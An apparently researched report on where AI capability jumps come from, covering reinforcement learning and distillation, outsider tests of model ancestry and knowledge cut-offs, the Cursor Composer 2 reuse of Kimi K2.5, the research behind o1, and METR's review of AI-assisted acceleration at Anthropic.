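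The distinction between new and existing ability becomes less clear on long tasks. In the 50-step programming task described earlier, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 will be about 0.4%. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will finish more than half the time. The base model could already do every individual step, but in practice the model has gained a new ability. Pass@k on short competition problems cannot detect such gains, which are the ones that matter most for programming agents. The small-model evidence is therefore a good reason to expect that a weak base model will limit later training, but it is a poor guide to how large a jump a strong one can still produce.

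### Distillation as a second route

An older or smaller model can also jump in capability by learning from a better one. DeepSeek fine-tuned six models from other developers on its 800,000 training examples, most of them step-by-step solutions. The models ranged from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3.

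Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation does not depend on the student finding a correct solution first. Yue and colleagues tested one of the six, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, from one upward. They conclude that the teacher's solutions had given the student new ways of reasoning.

A developer can combine the two methods by running expensive reinforcement learning on a strong model and then distilling the results into a cheaper one. Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train the V3 base model on synthetic text, but it found that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of the ability that reinforcement learning brought out in R1-Zero may therefore have come from those models.

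### Gains without retraining

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had noticed that a finished model could improve a great deal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of enhancement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding (another word for a harness), choosing the best of several answers, and generating training data. It compared them by estimating how much training compute would have produced the same improvement. The estimate was more than 5 times the original amount for most of the enhancements, and more than 20 times for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

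The review drew on published results instead of new experiments, and each estimate applies only to particular tasks. Its main claim has held up well, and Epoch AI's later estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining is within the same range. However, the extra training now takes more compute. R1's took about 5% of V3's chip-hours, several times the typical share in 2023.

Scaffolding has also remained important. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and attributed much of the progress to scaffolding around models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's comparison partly supports this, since GPT-4o scored 38.8% without any training as a reasoning model. But o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, set the 72% record, so the later gains probably came more from reinforcement learning. Scaffolding still made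 a large difference in 2026, as GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

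## How outsiders test whether a model was built on an older one

DeepSeek disclosed that it had built R1 on the V3 base model. Most leading developers give no such details, and a new product name can refer to a new base model, an old one with new post-training, or an old one further trained on newer data. Outsiders can still get some evidence by questioning the model to find out which months of news it has learned about, or by measuring how closely its answers match those of the suspected older model.

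### Dating a model by what it knows

To estimate a model's age, a tester asks it about events nobody could have predicted, sorts the answers by event date and looks for drops in accuracy. A sharp drop suggests where the training data ends.

The shape of the curve before that point may also show roughly where the original data stopped. People keep writing about an event for years, so text collected in October 2023 covers January 2022 much better than September 2023. If the developer later adds text from 2024 in mid-training, accuracy may dip for late 2023, near the end of the original data, and recover for 2024.

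In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a benchmark. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a DeepSeek model to draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. The DeepSeek model then graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

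An algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the drops. It divides the scores, in date order, into segments so as to minimise a penalised cost. With squared error, a common choice for finding changes in an average, the cost is

cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + λ × number of breaks

Here λ is the penalty for each extra break, so the tester doesn't have to decide the number of breaks in advance. Suppose 100 questions average 1.5 and the next 100 average 0.1. A break between them lowers the squared error by 98, so the algorithm adds one unless λ is larger than 98. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.4, the reduction would be only 0.5, and any sensible penalty would rule the break out.

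For xAI's Grok 4, the algorithm found two breaks close together, in November 2024 and January 2025. xAI gives November 2024 as the cut-off, but the model's self-reported date was about a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4's breaks were far apart, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first break and to 0.05 at the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text.

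Their own results give reason to doubt that reading. At least 11 models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot AI, have a break in the weeks of 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the news text that all nine collect may have changed.

Models built on the same base can also have different breaks. DeepSeek built both V3-0324 and R1-0528 on the V3 base model, and both have a break in July 2024, which matches the end of V3's pretraining data. But only V3-0324 has an earlier break, in September 2023. Differences in post-training probably produced it, since V3-0324 declined to answer 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for R1-0528. The last break in a model's curve looks like fairly good evidence of when its data ends, but an earlier one needs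 other evidence to support it.

### The inferred family tree of OpenAI's models

Members of an online forum have used knowledge dates to work out which OpenAI models share a base. Aaron Scher plotted accuracy by date and concluded that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably used GPT-4o's base model or pretraining data with newer text added, and that GPT-5.2 was different. A poster called bhalstead made a similar plot that included later models.

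Vladimir Nesov inferred from that plot that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all come from one pretraining run. GPT-4o's data ends in October 2023, according to both OpenAI and the test by Pęzik and colleagues. The later models' knowledge also covers the first half of 2024, but their accuracy dips for late 2023, as it would if OpenAI had updated an older base model through mid-training. Nesov added the reasoning model o3 to the group because he could think of no other base it might have used.

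GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023, so Nesov thinks OpenAI probably pretrained it separately. It instead has a deeper dip from mid-2024 to mid-2025, which he attributes to faulty mid-training or to the model failing to use knowledge it has. He suspects that OpenAI redid the mid-training for GPT-5.3 and again for GPT-5.4, which does well on early 2025. He has no doubt that GPT-5.5 had a new pretraining run, but he is less sure that GPT-5.2 is separate from GPT-5.1 and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are linked.

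Scher found that accuracy on his test halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The main objection came from another forum member, who argued that OpenAI had trained the newer model to admit ignorance more often, which would make it look less knowledgeable even if it had the same base. Scher replied that he thought the loss of recall was real, and that a developer could easily miss it on such an obscure test. He also plotted how often each model guessed instead of saying it did not know, and argued that GPT-5.2 would have guessed far less often than it did if refusals explained the drop.

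His check is a good one, and testers could improve it by scoring only the questions a model attempts. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 60% right. If new training teaches it to decline the 40% it is least sure of, its overall accuracy might fall to 50%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts would rise to 83%. A model trained on less text about the subject would attempt about as many questions as the original and get more of them wrong.

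Even this would not catch every case. Nesov points out that a model may treat its original cut-off as the present. Asked about someone who died in 2025, it might confidently answer that the person is alive, even though it learned of the death in mid-training.

Another forum member objected that GPT-5 almost certainly has a different base from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was built to handle images and sound as well as text and GPT-5 was not. GPT-4.1 weakens that argument, because it also lacks GPT-4o's sound features, yet separate evidence suggests it is related to GPT-4o. Michelle Pokrass, an OpenAI developer, said in a 2025 interview that the standard GPT-4.1 came from new mid-training and post-training on an older pretrained model, which she did not name. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that model was GPT-4o. In the experiments, a model trained on strings of numbers written by another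 model could pick up the other's preference for a particular animal, but generally only if both had started from the same weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other in this way.

No such evidence is available for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and knowledge dates cannot show whether OpenAI kept the same weights. OpenAI could have pretrained a model of the same size and design from scratch, on the old data plus some newer text, and the accuracy curve might look much the same. Nesov argues that the difference hardly matters for judging how far reinforcement learning can go, because a model of the same design trained with the same compute provides about the same starting point. It does matter for cost, since a developer that keeps the weights avoids paying for pretraining again. In either case, most of the gain must have come from later training.

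The table combines these inferences with the losses that OpenAI disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. The strength ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Model | Inferred origin | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o's base with new mid-training | Developer's interview; transfer of preferences | Strong |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | Same pretraining run, or the same design retrained | Dip in late 2023; loss in the same range | Moderate |
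| GPT-5.2 | Probably a separate run | No dip in late 2023; loss still in the old range | Weak |
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's base with new mid-training | Better recall of recent events; GPT-5.4's loss still in the old range | Weak |
| GPT-5.5 | New run | Lower loss, similar to GPT-4.5's | Strong |

The losses support the final row best, because reinforcement learning cannot lower pretraining loss. The losses alone would also fit a reuse of GPT-4.5's base, but that would have been expensive to run. For the earlier models, the losses are consistent with the tree but don't confirm it, since separate runs can reach the same loss.

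### SemiAnalysis's claim about OpenAI's pretraining

In late 2025, shortly before GPT-5.2 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI had lost the ability to pretrain and that its progress depended on reworking one old model.

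The figures OpenAI has since published fit the claim as SemiAnalysis worded it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI did finish one much larger pretraining run in that period, for GPT-4.5. The claim holds only because OpenAI withdrew that model so quickly that it hardly counts as broadly deployed.

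The figures do not show whether other runs failed, because the early part of the series covers only models OpenAI released. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that a new pretraining effort code-named Shallotpeat had run into problems and that OpenAI was applying the lessons to a model called Garlic. A forum member guessed that Shallotpeat was GPT-5.2 and that Garlic was GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which fits the dates.

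The broader reading, that OpenAI could no longer pretrain, did not hold up for long. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI said in an added footnote that its loss curve accelerated steeply in 2026. If the family tree is right, the claim describes OpenAI's position in 2025 well but does not apply to the jumps a year later.

### Statistical tests of ancestry

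Researchers have developed tests that compare a suspect model with a possible parent directly. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model tends to keep its parent's habits. They give both models the same short random texts, chosen so that the next token is hard to predict, and calculate how often the two produce the same one:

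agreement = number of prompts with the same next token / number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester repeats the comparison with a set of control models. The tester identifies a model as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every other model in the comparison. Each extra comparison could produce a false alarm by chance, so a statistical correction keeps the overall risk of one at 5%.

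On more than 600 open models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90% to 95% of the parents the test reported were correct (precision), and the test found the parent of 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). More prompts improved recall but reduced precision. On the larger and more varied of the two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts changed recall from 56% to 77% and precision from 95% to 92%.

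Using more prompts can lower precision because the test then picks up small differences that may have nothing to do with ancestry. Suppose a model agrees with one candidate on 43% of prompts and with the best control on 40%. That difference could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts, but it is statistically significant with 3,000. Even then, the model and the candidate may agree because their developers used similar data. The choice of controls affects precision even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other.

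In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether a newer model shares an older model's mistakes. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 on which the older model consistently prefers, by a wide margin, one wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. They then count how often the newer model chooses the same wrong answers when the options appear in different orders. In one example, an instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, and a smaller model from the next Qwen generation matched it on 10.

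Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. How far to trust a positive result depends on how common related pairs are. If one pair in 100 is related, among 10,000 pairs the test would flag about 88 of the 100 related ones and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated ones, so fewer than half of its positives would be correct. A positive result also does not prove that weights were copied, because Zhang and colleagues count models distilled from a source as related to it.

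Zhang and colleagues also re-tested Nikolić and colleagues' method and found that it depends heavily on how the tester accesses the model. They measured AUC, the chance that a test scores a random related pair above a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The older method scored 0.988 when every model received plain text to continue, but 0.556 when many models received the same text in a chat format, which is how customers' requests are usually sent. Stemma scored about 0.97 in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

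### When shared data looks like shared weights

The most serious problem for the OpenAI case appears in Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*. Their test gives each model 250 short texts to continue, most of them about facts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each text, it lists the 20 tokens the model ranks highest just before its final layers, and compares the lists from two models:

similarity = tokens in both lists / tokens in either list

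Two lists of 20 tokens score 0.38 if they share 11 tokens and 0.21 if they share seven. Wu and colleagues applied this score to 32 open models whose relationships they knew, and also calculated a version corrected for chance overlap in vocabulary.

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
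| Larger or smaller model of the same family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models with the highest similarity share no weights. The top two rows are based on only three pairs each, but Wu and colleagues found the same effect in models that other organisations had trained on the same data, including one with a completely different architecture. A developer's successive base models probably share much of their training text, so if GPT-5 scored high against GPT-4o, that could mean OpenAI reused the weights or only the data.

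The method is better at narrowing the list of candidate parents than at identifying the exact one. Wu and colleagues tested five of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, ranking 33 candidate parents for each. The true base was always in the top two but came first only once. In the other four cases, a close relative, such as the chat version of the same base, scored higher.

The methods also differ in what the tester must have access to.

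| Method | Access to the suspected parent | Access to the model under test | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge dates (Pęzik and colleagues) | None | Text answers, without web search | Open models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and closed ones |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Text continuations | Text continuations, ideally without a chat format | Open, 30 million to 4 billion |
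| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Probabilities of the answer options | Text answers | Open, 1.7 to 14 billion |
| Ranked tokens (Wu and colleagues) | Weights, or at least the top five output tokens | Same as for the parent | Open, 0.6 to 32 billion |

All three statistical tests have been validated only on small open models, and closed frontier models differ in ways that could make the tests fail. Developers of closed models rarely release the base model, so the tester must use a finished product as the suspected parent. Customers usually reach the model through a chat format, often with hidden instructions and reasoning. Outsiders also lack the right controls, which would be other base models from the same developer, trained on similar data.

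Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy post-training could hide a real relationship between models. They assume that adapting a model costs far less than pretraining it, so much of the parent's behaviour survives. None of the tests is designed to catch a developer who deliberately disguises a model's origin.

### Simpler clues and one confirmed case

Outsiders can compare two models' tokenizers without statistical tests, by checking how many tokens each service charges for the same text and whether the models share glitch tokens, which are rare strings that make particular models behave oddly. A different tokenizer is good evidence against shared weights, because a developer who changes it must retrain much of the model. Finding the same tokenizer proves little, since Microsoft's MAI models use the same one as OpenAI's even though Microsoft says it trained its first reasoning model from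 scratch.

Analysts also compare how often models use certain stock words, but a model can acquire the same patterns by training on another model's outputs. An internal model name leaked through a developer's software is more direct evidence. One such leak revealed that a model was built on an existing model, which the developer then confirmed.

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's announcement did not mention any outside model.

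Within hours of Composer 2's release, a developer called Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in data returned by the service, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. It pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January, and "rl" presumably stood for reinforcement learning. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that not mentioning the Kimi base had been "a miss". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also reports that Cursor confirmed the reuse. Moonshot AI said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

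This is a sound example of undisclosed reuse because both companies confirmed it and Cursor later described the training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. To check whether the extra pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it and compared how well each version predicted code with how well it performed after reinforcement learning. Composer 2's score therefore reflects the outside base model, the extra pretraining and the reinforcement learning, and the published results do not separate their contributions.

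Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Robinson's words, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), refer to all the compute used for the model. If he is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on later training as Moonshot AI had used on the base. Researchers designed most ancestry tests for much lighter fine-tuning. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 would make a valuable trial of those tests, because Composer 2's ancestry is known and its later training was so heavy.

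Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint again for Composer 2.5, released in May, and attributed the model's gains to more training, 25 times as many synthetic tasks and new reinforcement learning methods. It also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Customers may see the three models as equal steps in one series, even though only the first two share a base.

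## Long-running research and AI-assisted research

Others invented the training that transformed DeepSeek's and Cursor's base models. The public first saw large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, but researchers had been publishing pieces of the method for three years. It looked like a sudden invention because most of the pieces had worked, but often on models so weak that only specialists cared about the results, and OpenAI kept its later results private until it had a product. The earlier work became useful all at once when base models were good enough.

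### The research behind o1

In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier, a model that judges whether another model's solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The other model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model that wrote the solutions 30 times larger, which was early evidence that using more computation on each question could replace some of the computation used in training.

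Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. They put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With no extra training, Google's largest PaLM model solved 57% of a set of grade-school math problems, up from 18%. Small models didn't benefit because the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical.

Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned such reasoning into training data with a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model attempts a set of questions, and the researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. Apart from the hints, this approximates a simple form of reinforcement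 learning:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer correct) × ∇ ln p(reasoning, answer | question) ]

J is the expected number of correct answers, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights to increase it. E is an average over the model's attempts. The term 1(answer correct) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts have no effect. The GRPO algorithm that DeepSeek later used also makes the model less likely to repeat its wrong attempts. With STaR, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of the school problems, compared with 5.8% when the researchers trained it on answers alone. The method improved the model, but it still failed about nine problems in ten, too many for a commercial product.

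A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to check each step. They published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023, along with 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, the verifier picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and the team said they did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning, which was the obvious next step.

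OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which prompted its work on reasoning, in August 2022. It therefore had a suitable base model about two years before it released o1. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. Neither chart had numbers on its compute axis.

| Ingredient | Public before o1? |
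|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning improves answers | Yes, from January 2022 |
| Training a model on its own successful reasoning | Yes, from March 2022, on a small model |
| Checking each step | Yes, from May 2023, with the data |
| More computation per answer can replace a larger model | Yes, from October 2021, with further results in August 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning keeps paying off at large scale | No, apart from press rumours in 2023 about a project called Q* |
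| OpenAI's algorithm, training questions, rewards and base model | No, and not at the launch either |

An attentive outsider could therefore have predicted the direction of the research but not the date or the size of the gain. The papers also contained false leads. DeepSeek tried step-by-step verification but abandoned it, and R1-Zero succeeded without it. Outsiders still do not know whether o1's training used a step-by-step verifier.

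Rivals soon developed their own method. DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests within about four months. By October 2025, developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They add that the resulting gains came largely without larger training runs. OpenAI's most valuable secret may have been that the method worked at scale, which it revealed by releasing o1.

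### OpenAI's explanation of its gains in 2026

OpenAI similarly credits the lower pretraining losses of 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But in the same footnote, it reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" for its most recent models.

This agrees with gw's null hypothesis, that OpenAI released the results of two years of ordinary research together. The claim is also modest given Pachocki's argument in the essay. He wants laboratories to agree on common limits partly because AI could soon take over pretraining research, and a larger role for automation would have strengthened his case. But OpenAI gives no percentages and groups research with compute, so the footnote does not show which of the two mattered more. The footnote also covers only pretraining.

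Pachocki thinks the balance could change abruptly. He expects that AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, like the run of mathematical results described earlier. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. This difference is important because a program can check a formal proof with little compute, while a promising change to pretraining may fail when someone tries it on a large model, as many of Magic's ideas did.

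In a separate account from September 2026, OpenAI sees evidence that its researchers are writing code and running experiments faster, but calls such data hard to interpret. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones it cannot do. Those tasks then limit the pace of research, as does compute.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has a formal criterion for AI-assisted research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The criterion is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. To measure the pace, Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits one line to its record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the slopes:

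acceleration = points per year after the date / points per year before it

The top score among Anthropic's models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which would have taken about five more months to reach the same level. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the jump that Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of 87 hours on METR's measure, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. METR could confirm only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks are too short to measure more.

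A single model cannot show whether the pace has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only one point above the old trend line. It was less capable than Mythos, so it did not count towards the slope of the frontier.

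Anthropic could not rely on direct tests of research ability either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that this risk was low, and that the staff survey behind the argument was weak evidence.

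Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic also concluded that it had not met its criterion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that this card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

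### METR's review

METR's staff examined the question at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and compute, and records of which employees had contributed to progress, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The acceleration measured on the AECI alone was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

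METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models fit a steeper line better. On the same day, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the review found that the public version understated the acceleration.

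METR estimates AI's share of the acceleration by October 2026 at about 80% but warns that the number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's criterion. If AI caused 80% of the increase above the old pace, the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2 × (total acceleration − 1). Dividing the total acceleration by the pace without AI gives the effect of AI alone.

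| Total acceleration | Pace without AI | Effect of AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

At METR's central estimate, Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, but AI accounts for only part of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. By this arithmetic, she is right if the whole acceleration counts. If only AI's part counts, the total speedup would have to be about 2.7 times, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

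### Separating AI from people and computing power

Employees' impressions are a poor measure of how much AI contributes. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

METR's own trial in 2025 showed how wrong such impressions can be. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Afterwards they believed that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools were those of early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much current models help. METR tried to repeat it with 57 programmers and newer tools, but METR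 (2026) reported in February that the developers and tasks missing from the experiment might be the ones that gained most from AI.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but requires other assumptions. Starting from Anthropic's claim that its engineers were producing eight times as much code, METR (2026) estimated in July how much more each researcher was achieving. In the simplest version, a researcher's output grows by

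M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people would.

Even if that estimate is right, a laboratory whose researchers achieve 2.83 times as much does not necessarily progress 2.83 times as fast, because it also needs compute for experiments. A common simplification in economics is

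research output = labour^a × experimental compute^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and no extra chips, 2.83 times the labour produces only 1.7 times the research. This is one way individuals could make large gains while the company makes a much smaller one.

The same formula shows why research is so hard to separate from compute. Suppose AI doubles a laboratory's effective labour in the same year that the laboratory doubles its computing power for experiments. Research output doubles whatever the value of a. Without AI, it would have grown by a factor of 1.6 if a is 0.3, and 1.2 if a is 0.7. Because the public has no reliable estimate of a, two observers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about AI's contribution.

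METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out Todd's explanation for the year as a whole, though Mythos itself may still have benefited from a large training run. The finding covers only training compute. Anthropic could have used much more compute for experiments, or for running AI agents that help with research, and METR's public summary does not rule that out as a contributing cause.

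A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's post on OpenAI's losses, says that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than extra hardware. This does not show whether people or AI systems found those gains.

METR also says it may have overstated the effect, because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration is a return to normal, which would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning. But METR may have understated the effect if the newest models are improving faster still.

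Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI contributes.

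METR's judgement is still better evidence than a laboratory's judgement of itself. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free access to their models. It also reached a conclusion its own staff had not expected. Nobody has done a comparable public review of OpenAI, so the two companies' explanations are not equally well supported. OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss, while METR was explaining benchmark scores, which include the effects of post-training. AI could easily be the main cause of one company's acceleration and a minor cause of the other's.

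### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

AI can double the pace of research once without causing it to double again. The process sustains itself only if each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a feedback loop in which better AI makes research more productive, and that research makes the next generation of AI better. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities.

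Suppose a loop has three links with elasticities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.24, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2.4%, then about 0.6%, and the gains add up to roughly 13%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues find, on a rough calculation, that the real loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They published this in September, before METR's review of Anthropic. A twofold acceleration doesn't contradict their finding, since a loop can raise the pace a great deal even if each round of gains is smaller than the last.

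*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and a laboratory could pass the critical point before any acceleration is visible. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator would need to know how long each development cycle takes and how much of one model's improvement carries over to its successor.

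Even a strong loop would explain a steeper trend better than a single leap. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6. At Anthropic's old pace, two months were worth about 2.3 points on the AECI, so doubling the pace would have put Mythos about 2.3 points above the old trend line, but it was 5.8 points above. AI-assisted research at twice the old speed would therefore account for less than half of that jump. The rest must have another cause, such as a larger training run or an advance that Anthropic's researchers had worked on for longer. This estimate is rough because it relies on release dates, and Anthropic may have begun work on Mythos well before it finished Opus 4.6.

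## Undisclosed systems: past rumours and documented cases

Jumps in capability that outsiders cannot fully explain, such as the one to Claude Mythos Preview, tend to start rumours that a laboratory has something secret. Some of these rumours are now old enough to check, but they are a biased sample because people forget the ones that came to nothing.

### Four rumours and how they turned out

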